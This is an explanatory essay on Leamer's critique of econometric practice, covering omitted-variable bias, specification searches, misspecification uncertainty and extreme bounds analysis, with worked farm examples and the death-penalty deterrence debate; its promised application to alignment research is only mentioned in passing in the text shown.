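# Leamer's "con in econometrics" critique, the credibility revolution in economics, and what they suggest for alignment research

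## What a regression estimate claims, and how economists used it around 1980

Econometrics is the branch of economics that uses statistics to measure economic relationships, such as how much an extra year of school adds to a wage or how much a tax reduces consumption. Little of its data comes from experiments, so econometricians usually have to infer causes from records of events that happened for many reasons at once. In the early 1980s several leading econometricians argued in print that these inferences deserved little trust. Economists then changed their methods enough that Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, declared the complaint out of date, at least for microeconomics. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, now publish similar numbers, such as the rate at which a language model misbehaves,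 with error bars.

The best-known complaint came from Edward Leamer (1944–2025), an econometrician who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 1975 and later directed its economic forecasting centre (UCLA Faculty Association, *Ed Leamer (1944 - 2025)*, 2025). In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), first given as a lecture in January 1982, he asked economists to stop pretending that one chosen model yields an objective answer, and to show systematically how their conclusions change when their assumptions change.

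### Two outcomes for every plot

Leamer took his running example from farming, and four invented plots of land are enough to show the arithmetic.

A causal effect compares two outcomes for the same unit. The effect of fertilizer on a plot of land, for example, is the yield the plot would give with fertilizer minus the yield it would give without. Statisticians call these two yields potential outcomes. A farmer sees only one of them, because in a given season a plot either gets fertilizer or doesn't.

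The plots below are invented, so the table can show both. The farmer put 10 kg of fertilizer on plots C and D and none on A and B.

| Plot | Light (hours a day) | Yield without fertilizer (kg) | Yield with 10 kg (kg) | Yield the farmer sees (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 6 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 6 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 8 | 90 | 110 | 110 |

The true effect is 20 kg on every plot, but the farmer finds a difference of 30 kg between the average of C and D (105) and the average of A and B (75). The extra 10 kg comes from sunlight. C and D get more of it, and without fertilizer they would have averaged 85 against 75. This is called confounding, which occurs when something else that affects the outcome also differs between the treated and untreated units, so the comparison mixes its effect with the treatment's.

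Random assignment is the classic cure. There are six ways to pick two plots out of four for the fertilizer. Two of them give the farmer an estimate of 30, two give 10 and two give the correct 20, so the average over all six is exactly 20. Statisticians call such a procedure unbiased. Leamer warned against reading too much into the word, since a random draw can land on the very allocation that a careless farmer would have chosen, and in that case the estimate is just as wrong. (With four plots the chance of drawing C and D is one in six. With four hundred, a badly lopsided draw is very unlikely, which is the real merit of randomizing.)

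### Regression and the variable left out

Regression extends this comparison to treatments that come in many amounts and to several influences at once. The analyst writes down an equation, here

yield = a + b × fertilizer + g × light + everything else,

and the computer finds the values of a, b and g that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual yields as small as possible in total. The numbers b and g are coefficients. The coefficient b is the difference in yield that goes with one more kilogram of fertilizer when light stays the same. Light is in the equation as a control variable: its own effect isn't the point of the exercise, and the analyst includes it so that the fertilizer coefficient does not pick it up.

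An analyst who reads b as a causal effect assumes that "everything else" is unrelated to fertilizer once light is in the equation. The analyst also assumes a straight line, meaning that each extra kilogram of fertilizer raises yield by the same amount. Leamer pointed out that if this were true, a farmer facing fixed prices should buy either no fertilizer or an unlimited quantity. Nobody believes that, but infinitely many curves fit data from plots with only two levels of fertilizer equally well, so something other than the data has to rule most of them out.

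In the invented farm, b is 2 (kilograms of yield per kilogram of fertilizer) and g is 5 (kilograms per hour of light). Now suppose light is expensive to measure and the farmer leaves it out. Fertilized plots get 7 hours on average and unfertilized ones 5, so light rises by 2 hours per 10 kg of fertilizer, or r = 0.2 hours per kilogram. Each kilogram of fertilizer therefore arrives with 0.2 hours of extra light, and that light adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 kg of yield. The shorter regression credits all of it to the fertilizer:

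coefficient in the short regression = b + g × r = 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.

The term g × r is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if light does not matter (g = 0) or if light is unrelated to fertilizer (r = 0), and random assignment works by making r zero on average. The bias can be positive or negative. If the farmer had favoured shady plots, with light falling by half an hour per kilogram of fertilizer, the short regression would give 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and a useful fertilizer would look harmful.

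Measuring light and putting it back in the equation corrects the estimate. In the table, plots B and C get the same 6 hours of light, and they differ by exactly 20 kg. The correction requires some plots like these, so that light and fertilizer are not perfectly correlated. In Leamer's lecture, a farmer notices better yields under trees where birds roost and credits the droppings, while a colleague with the same data credits the shade. If every shaded plot has birds and every open plot has none, no regression can separate the two effects. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that two different explanations imply the same data.

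Reverse causality is a separate problem, in which the outcome influences the treatment. Angrist and Pischke give the example of school research, which often found that children in smaller classes did worse on standardized tests, even after researchers controlled for demographic variables. This was probably in part because schools put struggling children into smaller classes.

Adding controls can also make an estimate misleading. Some of the same school studies held total spending per pupil constant while estimating the effect of class size. But smaller classes require more teachers, so a school with smaller classes and the same spending per pupil must spend less on something else. The coefficient then measures the combined effect of smaller classes and lower spending elsewhere, which is not what researchers wanted to know.

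### What the standard error measures

If the farmer had used different plots, the estimate would have been somewhat different. The standard error measures this variation. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the average of the estimates that many samples of the same size would give. The analyst has only one sample and estimates the standard error from the scatter within it.

As an illustration, Leamer imagined giving rulers to a room of volunteers, who measure a coin's width and get an average of 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms with the same number of volunteers would quadruple the sample and halve the standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

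A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above, which for the coin is roughly 1.30 to 1.35 millimetres. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the value that the estimates centre on. That value is the coin's true width only if the rulers are accurate.

An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero, which happens when the estimate is more than about two standard errors from zero. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is called the t-value. If the true coefficient were zero and the rest of the model were right, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero less than one time in twenty. Statistical significance does not mean that the effect is large or important, or that the coefficient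 is causal.

Suppose the farmer now uses many real plots, again omits light, and gets the short regression's coefficient of 3 with a standard error of 0.4. The t-value is 7.5, so the result is highly significant. The farmer's arithmetic is correct, but the confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8 and misses the true value of 2. With four times as many plots and the same pattern of sunlight, the interval would typically narrow to about 2.6 to 3.4 and miss by more.

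### Empirical economics around 1980

Economists at the time mostly used ready-made data. Hamermesh (2012), in *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, classified 748 articles from three leading American journals, taking one year from each decade. Almost all the articles from 1963, 1973 and 1983 were either theory or work on ready-made data. These data were typically government statistics on the whole economy or, from the early 1970s, large household surveys that researchers processed laboriously on mainframe computers. In his update, *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (2025), Hamermesh reports that studies using the authors' own data or experiments made up less than 4% of articles four decades ago and more than half in 2024.

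Once the data were on the machine, though, running one more regression took little effort. Leamer described colleagues at the computer terminal fitting many models, perhaps thousands. The data banks of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, held about 2,000 series on the national economy, most of which might conceivably affect national output. But there were fewer than thirty annual observations to show which ones mattered. A regression with thirty coefficients can fit thirty observations perfectly whatever the variables are, so an analyst had to leave out nearly all of the series, and there are about 265 trillion ways to pick even five control variables from 2,000.

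Economists had few experiments to rely on. Leamer could point to laboratory studies of markets by Charles Plott and Vernon Smith, and to a field trial of income support in Seattle and Denver, but he treated randomized experiments as rare in economics. *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025), which tracks methods in the working papers of the NBER and a European counterpart, finds randomized trials in only 0.8% of papers even in 2000. Instrumental variables, a technique that uses an outside factor that shifts the treatment, appeared in 3.3% of papers in 1980. Angrist and Pischke judge that economists of that period mostly applied it mechanically, without explaining why the outside factor made for a good experiment.

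Angrist and Pischke also write that the typical data set of the time was a fairly short series of observations over time in which the outcome and its supposed causes shared a strong trend. Any two quantities that climb steadily will correlate, even if they are unrelated. David Hendry, then at the London School of Economics, made this point jokingly in *Econometrics: Alchemy or Science?* (1980) by showing that cumulative rainfall, which can only go up, gave an excellent fit to the British price level. He wanted economists to test their fitted models much harder and discard the ones that failed, but he did not conclude that econometrics was alchemy.

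Christopher Sims instead criticized the large, many-equation models that governments and banks used to forecast the whole economy. The builders of such a model have to solve the identification problem many times over. Data on prices and quantities show only where supply and demand met, which isn't enough to work out either curve. The standard solution is to find something that moves one curve but not the other. In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) accepted that weather can do this for grain, since it affects the harvest but has little effect on appetite. He denied that the builders of large models had nearly enough restrictions of that quality.

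The Federal Reserve Board and MIT built a model of the American economy that treated more than 90 variables as exogenous, meaning that nothing inside the model influenced them. Sims thought many of these were treated this way by default. Export volumes and farm prices were exogenous because explaining them would have taken the builders too far from their main interests. Federal spending was exogenous because it was a policy variable, although governments adjust spending to the state of the economy. Even a restriction that looks safe, such as assuming that Brazilian weather affects only the supply of coffee, can fail when people anticipate events. American consumers who read about a frost in Brazil may stockpile coffee before the price goes up, so the weather belongs in the demand equation too.

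Sims called the identification of these models "incredible". Two years later, Sims (1982) restated the objection, arguing that the restrictions were mainly simplifications that the builders had chosen to avoid conflict with the data. Restrictions chosen this way don't add the knowledge from outside the data that identification requires.

Sims did not want to scrap the models, because he thought they forecast usefully. This was consistent with his criticism, since false restrictions can even reduce forecast errors. A model with fewer free coefficients picks up less noise. The farm example shows that a causally wrong coefficient can still predict well. A farmer who has never measured light and wants to forecast the yield of plots fertilized in the old way should use the biased coefficient of 3, because extra fertilizer will still come with extra sun. The 3 fails only when the farmer starts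 fertilizing plots without regard to light, and each kilogram then adds 2. So a good forecasting record is weak evidence that a coefficient is causal. As the macroeconomist Lawrence Christiano recounts, Sims proposed the vector autoregression, a system of equations that drops the doubtful exclusions and relates each variable to the past values of all of them. Sims estimated one with six variables.

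Readers of an economics journal in 1983 saw little of this. They saw a coefficient and a standard error, perhaps 3 and 0.4, which could have come from a well-run experiment, from a regression that left out light, or from the result the researcher liked best out of a thousand regressions. What else should readers need to see before they believe the estimate?

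## Specification searches and the uncertainty that standard errors omit

Leamer thought that a standard error leaves out two things readers need to know about: the search that led to the reported estimate and the bias in that estimate. The bias can be large even when the researcher ran only one regression and reported it faithfully.

These problems can occur separately. A farmer who chooses an equation before the harvest but leaves out light gets a biased estimate without having searched. Randomizing the fertilizer correctly prevents that bias, but an agronomist who does so, measures the effect on twenty aspects of plant health and publishes only the significant one has still searched.

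### Six kinds of search

In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, Leamer recalls coming to the subject as a graduate student at the University of Michigan in the late 1960s. The economics faculty were building a model of the national economy in the basement, but the theory of inference they taught on the top floor assumed that the researcher knew the model before the data arrived. He called the basement work a specification search. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, covering variables, sample, functional form, measure and method of inference. In a specification search, a researcher tries several specifications on the same data and chooses which to report after seeing the results.

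Leamer's *Specification Searches* (1978) distinguishes six varieties, each with its own consequences for inference. On the farm they might look like this:

| Kind of search | What the researcher wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis testing | To choose between rival claims | Does fertilizer raise yields at all? |
| Interpretive | To sharpen weak evidence with outside knowledge | Rainfall gets an absurdly large coefficient, so the analyst restricts it to a plausible range |
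| Simplification | A shorter equation that works nearly as well | Drop soil depth, which barely changes the forecasts |
| Proxy | A usable measure of something hard to observe | Try hours of sun, tree cover and soil temperature as measures of light |
| Data selection | The right observations | Leave out the year of the flood |
| Post-data model construction | An explanation for a surprise | Fertilizer appears harmful, so the analyst thinks of light and adds it |

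All six searches can be legitimate, but they support different conclusions. A simplification search is harmless if the farmer wants a short forecasting equation and nobody concludes that soil depth has no effect. An interpretive search is defensible if the analyst states the outside knowledge used, so that a reader who disagrees can discount the result. Trying three proxies for light is reasonable, but if the analyst keeps whichever one makes fertilizer look best, the usual significance test no longer applies.

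Post-data model construction is the hardest kind of specification search to judge. Leamer imagined a researcher who expects a positive coefficient, gets a negative one, and then finds another variable that makes it positive when included. The new variable may well belong in the equation, but the researcher would not have looked for it if the first estimate had been positive, and has now used the same data both to suggest the model and to support it. Leamer calls this double-counting in *Planning, Criticism, and Revision* (1989).

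The same paper separates planned responses to data from unplanned ones. Stepwise regression, in which a computer adds or removes variables according to their t-values, is a planned search because it follows a fixed rule. Anyone can estimate its error rate by running it on thousands of artificial data sets in which nothing has an effect and counting how often it reports one. Leamer also counts predictable human decisions as planned, such as always adding a curve when the plotted points bend. But if an odd pattern gives an analyst a new theoretical idea, nobody can work out what idea the analyst would have had if the data had looked different, so nobody can calculate an error rate for the whole procedure.

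### What selection does to the error rate

Suppose a researcher tests twenty treatments, none of which has any effect, on separate sets of plots. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance that all twenty correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. If the researcher publishes only the significant result, readers will believe its error rate was 5%.

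The published estimate will also be too large. If the researcher picks the highest of twenty independent, unbiased estimates, it will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the truth. This is why Leamer wrote in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* that unbiasedness and the other textbook concepts lose their meaning after a search.

The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent. Twenty regressions with the same treatment, the same outcome and slightly different control variables give similar answers, so they give fewer independent chances of a false positive. If the twenty fall into four independent groups, with identical results inside each group, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all twenty give identical results, it is 5%, the same as for a single test. So readers need to know more than the number of regressions a researcher ran to judge how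 much to discount the result.

In 1983 the economist Michael Lovell proposed a rule of thumb for a common kind of search, in which a researcher has c candidate variables and reports the k that perform best. If a reported variable looks significant at level a, Lovell's rule puts the true level at

1 − (1 − a)^(c/k).

For the best 2 of 10 candidates at a nominal 5%, the exponent is 5 and the true level is about 23%. For the best 2 of 100, the true level is about 92%. The exponent makes sense if the researcher splits the ten candidates into two groups of five and reports the best from each, since each reported variable then had five chances to pass the test. Picking the best two of all ten is slightly different. If the candidates are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the best one passes the 5% test 40% of the time and the runner-up 9% of the time. These average to 24%, so the rule's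 23% is a decent approximation in this case.

A researcher can also use the same calculation to find the nominal level needed for a given true level. To have a true level of 5% after choosing the best 2 of 10, the researcher should require a nominal level of about 1%, which means a t-value of about 2.6 instead of 2. Hoover (2012), in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*, notes that Lovell himself recommended that researchers keep searching but use a stricter nominal level the more they search.

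Real economic variables move together, so Lovell also ran a simulation. He took twenty actual macroeconomic series, built artificial outcomes from some of them plus random noise, and tested whether three mechanical search procedures could recover the right variables. One was stepwise regression, another maximized the fit (adjusted for the number of variables), and the third chose the set whose weakest t-value was highest. According to Hoover, all three picked wrong variables far more often than the nominal 5%, and the procedures that made fewer of these mistakes missed more of the right variables. Lovell doubted that cheaper computing had brought a proportional gain in knowledge. Spanos (2000), who quotes him on this, compares such searches to drawing the target after firing the gun, which shows nothing about the shooter's aim.

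Still, refusing to revise a model after seeing the data can lead to a worse mistake than revising it. Hoover illustrates this with an example from Søren Johansen, a simulated series with a true mean of 10 in which each value depends strongly on the one before. An analyst who treats the 100 observations as independent gets a 95% interval of about 8.7 to 9.6 and wrongly rejects a mean of 10. If the analyst checks the leftover errors, sees that they are related over time and revises the model, the interval widens to about 6.9 to 11.4, which includes the true mean.

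Hoover and Stephen Perez also tested a more careful search procedure, based on the methods of David Hendry and his colleagues. It starts with every candidate variable in the equation and deletes weak ones one at a time, along several different paths. After each deletion it runs a battery of tests and restores the variable if the equation fails. It searches two overlapping parts of the sample and keeps only the variables that survive in both. Hoover and Perez ran it on data for 107 countries, with 36 candidate variables and artificial outcomes that depended on 0, 3, 7 or 14 of those variables. It kept irrelevant variables at about the nominal rate or less, and found the relevant ones nearly as often as a researcher who already knew the right equation would have.

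That is a strong answer to Lovell's pessimism, but the simulation made the procedure's task easier by always including the variables that truly mattered among the 36 candidates. In the farm example, searching through every variable in a data set that omits light will still give the wrong coefficient for fertilizer.

### Fraud, overfitting, p-hacking and forking paths

A specification search differs from fraud, which means inventing or altering data, or lying about what one did. Leamer thought that searches were often well intentioned. The distinction is less clear when a researcher knows of results that contradict the published one and does not report them. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, defends properly conducted data mining but distinguishes it from the "strong" kind, in which an investigator tries hundreds of estimates and reports a favourite even though others contradict it.

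A model overfits when it captures the noise in its sample as well as the pattern. Searching makes this more likely, but a single regression with too many coefficients can overfit without any search. The usual check is how well the model predicts data that were not used to build it. Clark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, ran simulations similar to Lovell's and found that such forecast comparisons help prevent overfitting caused by data mining. They do not catch omitted variables, because a model with a biased coefficient like the farmer's can forecast well.

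Researchers usually report statistical significance as a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A result with p < 0.05 is significant at the 5% level. In p-hacking, a researcher searches through different exclusions, measures or control variables until the p-value falls below the significance threshold, then reports that version.

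But a researcher can have the same problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, ask what the researcher would have done if the data had been different. They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better at mathematics when the problems are about health care, and Republicans when the problems are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one of these patterns in the data and runs a single, reasonable test of it. Different data would have led to a different test, and many of the possible data sets would have led to a significant result.

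Suppose there is no real pattern, and an analyst looks at the results for men and women and tests only the group in which the pattern looks stronger. At the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, even though the analyst ran only one test. The number of comparisons to adjust for is therefore the number the researcher could have made had the data been different, as *Advice for a Young Economist at Heart* (2020) puts it, rather than the number actually made.

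Gelman and Loken's real examples come mostly from psychology. One study linked the arm circumference of male students to their views on redistributing wealth, with a stronger link among men of higher status. In the American sample, this difference was not significant on the questionnaire scale the researchers had used in Denmark, but it became significant after they removed two questions that worked poorly in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that the removal may have made perfect sense, but they object that the researchers decided on it after seeing the data, so the p-value doesn't mean what it normally would. Rubin shows that a textbook precaution can have the same effect. He describes a researcher who finds that self-esteem scores are lopsided and takes their logarithm before comparing men with women. The transformation makes the scores more suitable for the test, but it raises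 the chance of a false positive because the researcher chose it in response to the data.

The distinction from p-hacking matters because, as *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018) warns, if critics concentrate on misconduct, scientists who have neither falsified data nor p-hacked will wrongly assume that their research is fine.

Disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem either. Leamer objected to proposals that researchers simply record and publish every model they tried, because readers given a list of 300 regressions have no method for adjusting the conclusion. He called this "transparency without accountability". That seems too harsh where a rule such as Lovell's applies, since the list provides the number of candidate variables (c) and the number selected (k), but he has a point about unplanned searches.

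### The bias that a larger sample leaves in place

Suppose now that the researcher really did run one regression, chosen in advance. The estimate is still the sum of three parts:

estimate = true effect + bias + sampling error.

The sampling error averages zero over many samples, and its variance, S, is the square of the usual standard error. The bias is a fixed number, such as the 1 kg that sunlight added to the farmer's coefficient. The analyst doesn't know it, but usually has some idea of how large it could be. Leamer represented this idea by a probability distribution with mean zero and variance M. Bayesians call M a prior variance because it describes what the analyst believes before looking at the data.

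If the bias and the sampling error are unrelated, their variances add, so

variance of (estimate − true effect) = S + M.

Leamer derived this for the intercept and slope of a regression together, so his S and M are matrices, but for a single coefficient they are ordinary numbers. He called S the sampling uncertainty and M the misspecification uncertainty. Allowing for misspecification increases the total uncertainty but does not change the estimate, because a bias that is as likely to be positive as negative gives no reason to move it in either direction.

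Suppose the sampling standard deviation is 1 and the standard deviation of the bias is 2. The total standard deviation is then √(1 + 4), or 2.24. An estimate of 3 has a conventional 95% interval from 1 to 5, which excludes zero, but an interval based on the total runs from about −1.5 to 7.5. Quadrupling the sample halves the sampling standard deviation to 0.5 but reduces the total only to √(0.25 + 4), or 2.06. Even an infinite sample would leave it at 2. The published result would still look twice as precise after the sample is quadrupled, because the conventional standard error includes only sampling error.

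The wider interval describes what a person with that M ought to believe after seeing the estimate. It is not a confidence interval in the usual sense. Repetitions of the same flawed study would all share the same bias, so their intervals would not contain the truth at any guaranteed rate.

In Leamer's coin example, the standard error is 0.013 millimetres. If the rulers could all share an error of about 0.03 millimetres, three more rooms of volunteers would reduce the total uncertainty only from 0.033 to 0.031 millimetres. Leamer called adding volunteers a silly way to improve the measurement and recommended a micrometer.

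Leamer saw medical research on diet and heart disease as a good example of how to handle this problem. Japanese people ate less cholesterol than Americans and had less heart disease, but they also differed in many other ways. Pigs on high-cholesterol diets developed blocked arteries, but the same might not be true of people. More comparisons of these kinds would have reduced sampling uncertainty (S) but done little about misspecification uncertainty (M), so researchers turned to an expensive randomized trial.

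### How well the premises hold

Leamer claimed that the data contain no information about the size of the bias, which is correct for a given regression. If the short regression on the farm gives 3, the true effect could be 2 with a bias of 1, or 3 with no bias, or −1 with a bias of 4. All of these imply the same data on fertilizer and yields, so no test on those data can favour one over another. Other data can help. Once the farmer measures light, the farmer can estimate the size of its contribution. And if several studies estimate the same effect with unrelated biases, their results will differ by more than sampling error can explain, and the excess indicates roughly how large the biases tend to be, though it would not reveal a bias that all the studies share.

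Leamer also claimed that experiments differ from other studies only in degree. In his model, randomization makes M exactly zero, which looks like a difference in kind, but he used a deliberately absurd story to show how randomization could fail in practice. A technician carries the calculator that generates the random numbers into the field and fertilizes a plot only when the number is small. The calculator heats up in the sun and produces large numbers, while in the shade it produces small ones, so the shaded plots get the fertilizer. Anyone who admits that something like this could happen, or that an assistant might mismeasure the fertilizer, must also admit that M is above zero. But Leamer conceded that M is small enough to ignore in many experiments, and that this is very rarely true outside experiments. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one study and 2 in another, calling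 the difference one of degree is accurate but not very informative.

Combining different kinds of studies should reduce M. If two studies estimate the same effect and their biases are independent, the variance of their average bias is (M + M)/4, or M/2. With the earlier numbers, one study has a total standard deviation of 2.24, and quadrupling its sample reduces that only to 2.06. Averaging two such studies reduces it to √((1 + 4)/2), or 1.58.

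Studies with independent biases are hard to find. If ten farms all put their fertilizer on the sunny plots, their results share a bias that averaging does not remove. Partly correlated biases also make averaging less effective. If the biases of two studies have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a bias variance of 0.75M instead of 0.5M, and adding more studies with the same correlation could never bring it below 0.5M. Leamer said the best example he knew of qualitatively different evidence in economics was Milton Friedman's work on the permanent income hypothesis, the idea that people base their spending on their expected long-run income. He had trouble finding other examples.

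An analyst could instead try to reduce M by controlling for everything that matters, but Leamer argued that the list of such variables has no natural end. An analyst who includes light should also consider rainfall, then temperature, soil depth and soil grade. He used the term "horizon" for the set of possibilities an analyst takes into account. An experimenter can reasonably keep the horizon narrow, because randomization makes it unlikely that any omitted variable is closely related to the treatment. Without an experiment, the analyst has to keep adding variables until it seems safe to stop, and can't rule out that the next one would have reversed the result.

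Standard diagnostic tests are not much help here. A test for a specific problem, such as errors that are correlated over time, only covers a possibility the analyst has already thought of. A general test of fit will reject any model if the sample is large enough, because no model is exactly true. Leamer thought the only way to find out whether the range of models under consideration was too narrow was to study anomalies in the data, as Sherlock Holmes would.

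This brings back the specification search, because adding a variable in response to an anomaly is post-data model construction. Leamer proposed a way to discount it. Suppose an analyst regresses yield on fertilizer alone and says beforehand that the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. The coefficient comes out at −0.5, and the analyst now blames light, which falls by half an hour for each kilogram of fertilizer. Since the bias equals light's coefficient times −0.5, the earlier statement implies a standard deviation of 1 for light's coefficient. A light coefficient of 5 would make fertilizer's estimated effect positive, but it is five standard deviations from zero. The analyst may still reach that conclusion if the evidence is strong enough, but can't claim to have no prior view about light after saying that a large bias was unlikely. Leamer admitted that this takes "a discipline that is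 lacking even in its author". His more practical advice was to ask, before seeing the data, what one would do if the coefficient had the wrong sign, and to include from the start any omitted variable that comes to mind.

### Whose M?

The obvious objection is that M is subjective, so a researcher who likes the result can choose a small M and a critic can choose a large one. A large enough M can also explain away any evidence against a theory. Leamer observed that if a study found people buying more of a good because its price had risen, economists would attribute the finding to bias and keep believing that demand curves slope down.

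Leamer agreed that M is a matter of opinion. But using the conventional standard error means assuming that M is zero, which is also an opinion, and one that hardly anyone holds outside a good experiment. He therefore wanted researchers to report how the conclusion depends on the assumption ("The mapping is the message," as he put it), without insisting on one assumption.

If an estimate is 3 and its standard error is 1, for instance, the estimate stays more than two total standard deviations above zero as long as the standard deviation of the bias is below about 1.1. A researcher can publish that threshold without choosing an M. Readers who think the bias is probably smaller can accept that the effect is positive, and other readers can see that their disagreement is about the size of the bias. An economist who wants to dismiss an unwelcome estimate likewise has to say how large the bias would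 need to be to justify dismissing it.

Researchers can often also tell the direction of the bias, in which case a distribution centred on zero discards information. A farmer who knows that the fertilizer went to the sunny plots knows that the coefficient of 3 is probably too high, and can treat 3 as a rough upper limit even without knowing the size of the bias. If the farmer puts the bias at about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected estimate is 2. Combined with the sampling standard error of 0.4 from the larger set of plots, the total standard deviation is 0.64 and the interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, which now includes the true value. Leamer's result allows for this, since he said that the estimate can be left unadjusted only when the direction of the bias is unknown. The mapping then has to show how the answer varies with the expected bias as well as with M.

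Economists in 1983 already published some sensitivity analysis, usually a table with a few columns that used different control variables. Leamer complained that these tables covered only a tiny fraction of the assumptions a reader might hold, and that the researcher picked the columns. But he also wrote that one could go mad trying to report how the results depend on every assumption, because there are infinitely many to vary. Someone therefore has to decide which assumptions are worth varying, and that decision is open to the same suspicion as the choice of a single model. For lists of control variables, he proposed a mechanical method called extreme bounds analysis, which reports the lowest and highest estimates that a stated family of specifications can produce.

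## Fragile inferences and extreme bounds analysis

Leamer called an inference fragile if minor changes in the assumptions behind it can reverse it, and he thought readers should not believe fragile inferences. Fragility depends on the data and the assumptions, not on how many regressions the researcher ran. *S-values* (Leamer 2015) illustrates this with a puzzle. One researcher runs a single regression and publishes it. Another runs a thousand, publishes the same regression and also reports the other 999. The puzzle is why anyone should trust one publication more than the other, since the equation and the data are identical. Readers of either publication need to know what the other 999 regressions show, which only the second researcher reports.

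Leamer designed extreme bounds analysis to give readers that information about control variables in two numbers. If the numbers are close, every specification in a stated family leads to much the same conclusion. He wrote in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* that if they are far apart, he would suspend judgement or work harder to narrow the family.

### Finding the extremes

The analyst names the coefficient of interest, called the focus coefficient, and sorts the other variables into important ones, which every regression must include, and doubtful ones, whose coefficients the analyst thinks may well be zero. The bounds are the lowest and highest estimates of the focus coefficient that any way of handling the doubtful variables can produce. If the bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, the sign of the effect is fragile.

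"Any treatment" covers more than including or omitting each doubtful variable. Suppose the farmer's doubtful variables are spring and summer rainfall. Including or omitting each one gives four regressions. But the farmer could have recorded the same information as total rainfall and the difference between the seasons. Dropping the difference forces spring and summer rainfall to share one estimated coefficient, which none of the original four regressions did, so the new pair of variables can give a different range of estimates from the same data. Ericsson's *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis* credits Leamer and Herman Leonard with the solution of searching over all linear combinations of the doubtful variables. The farmer may then replace the two rainfall variables with any weighted sum of them, using positive or negative weights.

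There are infinitely many such sums, but the analyst needs only two regressions to find the bounds, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none:

midpoint = (estimate with all + estimate with none) / 2

half-width = ½ × √(χ² × fall in variance).

The chi-square statistic, χ², measures how much worse the regression fits without the doubtful variables, relative to the noise in the data. The fall in variance from dropping them is the squared standard error with all of them included minus the squared standard error with none. Both standard errors have to use the full regression's estimate of the noise.

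The formula comes from geometry. With two doubtful variables, their estimated coefficients from the full regression are a point in the plane, and leaving both variables out corresponds to the origin. Including only a weighted sum of the two variables confines the coefficients to a straight line through the origin, and least squares picks the point on that line that fits best. If we rescale the axes so that the squared distance from the full estimate equals the loss of fit in chi-square units, the best-fitting point is the one nearest the full estimate, at the foot of the perpendicular from the full estimate to the line. As the weights change, the line rotates and the foot of the perpendicular traces a circle. The segment from the origin to the full estimate is a diameter of this circle, and its length is √χ².

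The focus coefficient changes in proportion to changes in the doubtful coefficients, just as fertilizer's coefficient changed with the size of light's effect. The midpoint is therefore its value at the centre of the circle, which is the average of its values at the two ends of the diameter. Its extremes lie one radius from the centre, along the line on which it changes fastest. If it changes by k per unit of distance along that line, the half-width is k × √χ² / 2.

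We can calculate k from the standard errors. On the rescaled paper, sampling error in the doubtful coefficients has a variance of 1 in every direction, so it adds k² to the variance of the full estimate of the focus coefficient. The regression without the doubtful variables doesn't have this extra noise, so the variance of its estimate is lower by k².

With more doubtful variables the circle becomes a sphere, or an ellipsoid on the original axes. This agrees with *Sets of Posterior Means with Bounded Variance Priors* (Leamer, 1982), which shows that estimates combining the data with prior beliefs lie in an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the limits placed on the variance of those beliefs. So the extreme bounds also cover the estimates of people who think the doubtful coefficients are probably near zero, without insisting that any of them is exactly zero.

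Suppose the estimate is 2.0 with all the doubtful variables (standard error 1.0) and 3.0 with none of them (standard error 0.6). Dropping the variables lowers the variance by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. The midpoint of the two estimates is 2.5.

| Chi-square for the doubtful variables | Half-width | Extreme bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 0.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
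| 49 | 2.8 | −0.3 to 5.3 |

The top row uses the smallest value of χ² that is consistent with the two estimates. An analyst with a single doubtful variable would also get this row, because there are no other doubtful variables to combine it with and the bounds are the two estimates themselves. In the bottom row the sign is fragile, but a journal table with one column for each regression would show 2.0 and 3.0 in all three cases, and readers would probably conclude that the result was stable.

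### Executions and murders

Leamer demonstrated the method by examining whether the death penalty deters murder. The US Supreme Court had created a de facto moratorium on executions in 1972 with *Furman v. Georgia*. In a 1975 paper, the economist Isaac Ehrlich used national data from the 1930s to the 1960s to estimate that each additional execution may have prevented seven or eight murders. The Court cited his paper in *Gregg v. Georgia*, the 1976 decision that allowed executions to resume, although the lead opinion called the statistical evidence on deterrence inconclusive.

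As Angrist and Pischke recount, critics soon showed that Ehrlich's result changed with the functional form, the control variables and especially the sample. The significant deterrent effect seemed to depend on the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose. The critics argued that something else could have caused the rise in murders. Ehrlich disputed their claims about functional form and said the 1960s belonged in the sample because they provided useful variation in executions. Running more regressions could not settle this dispute, because the answer depended on how much else affecting murder changed in those years. If a lot did, the years with the largest changes in executions would be the most misleading part of the sample rather than the most informative.

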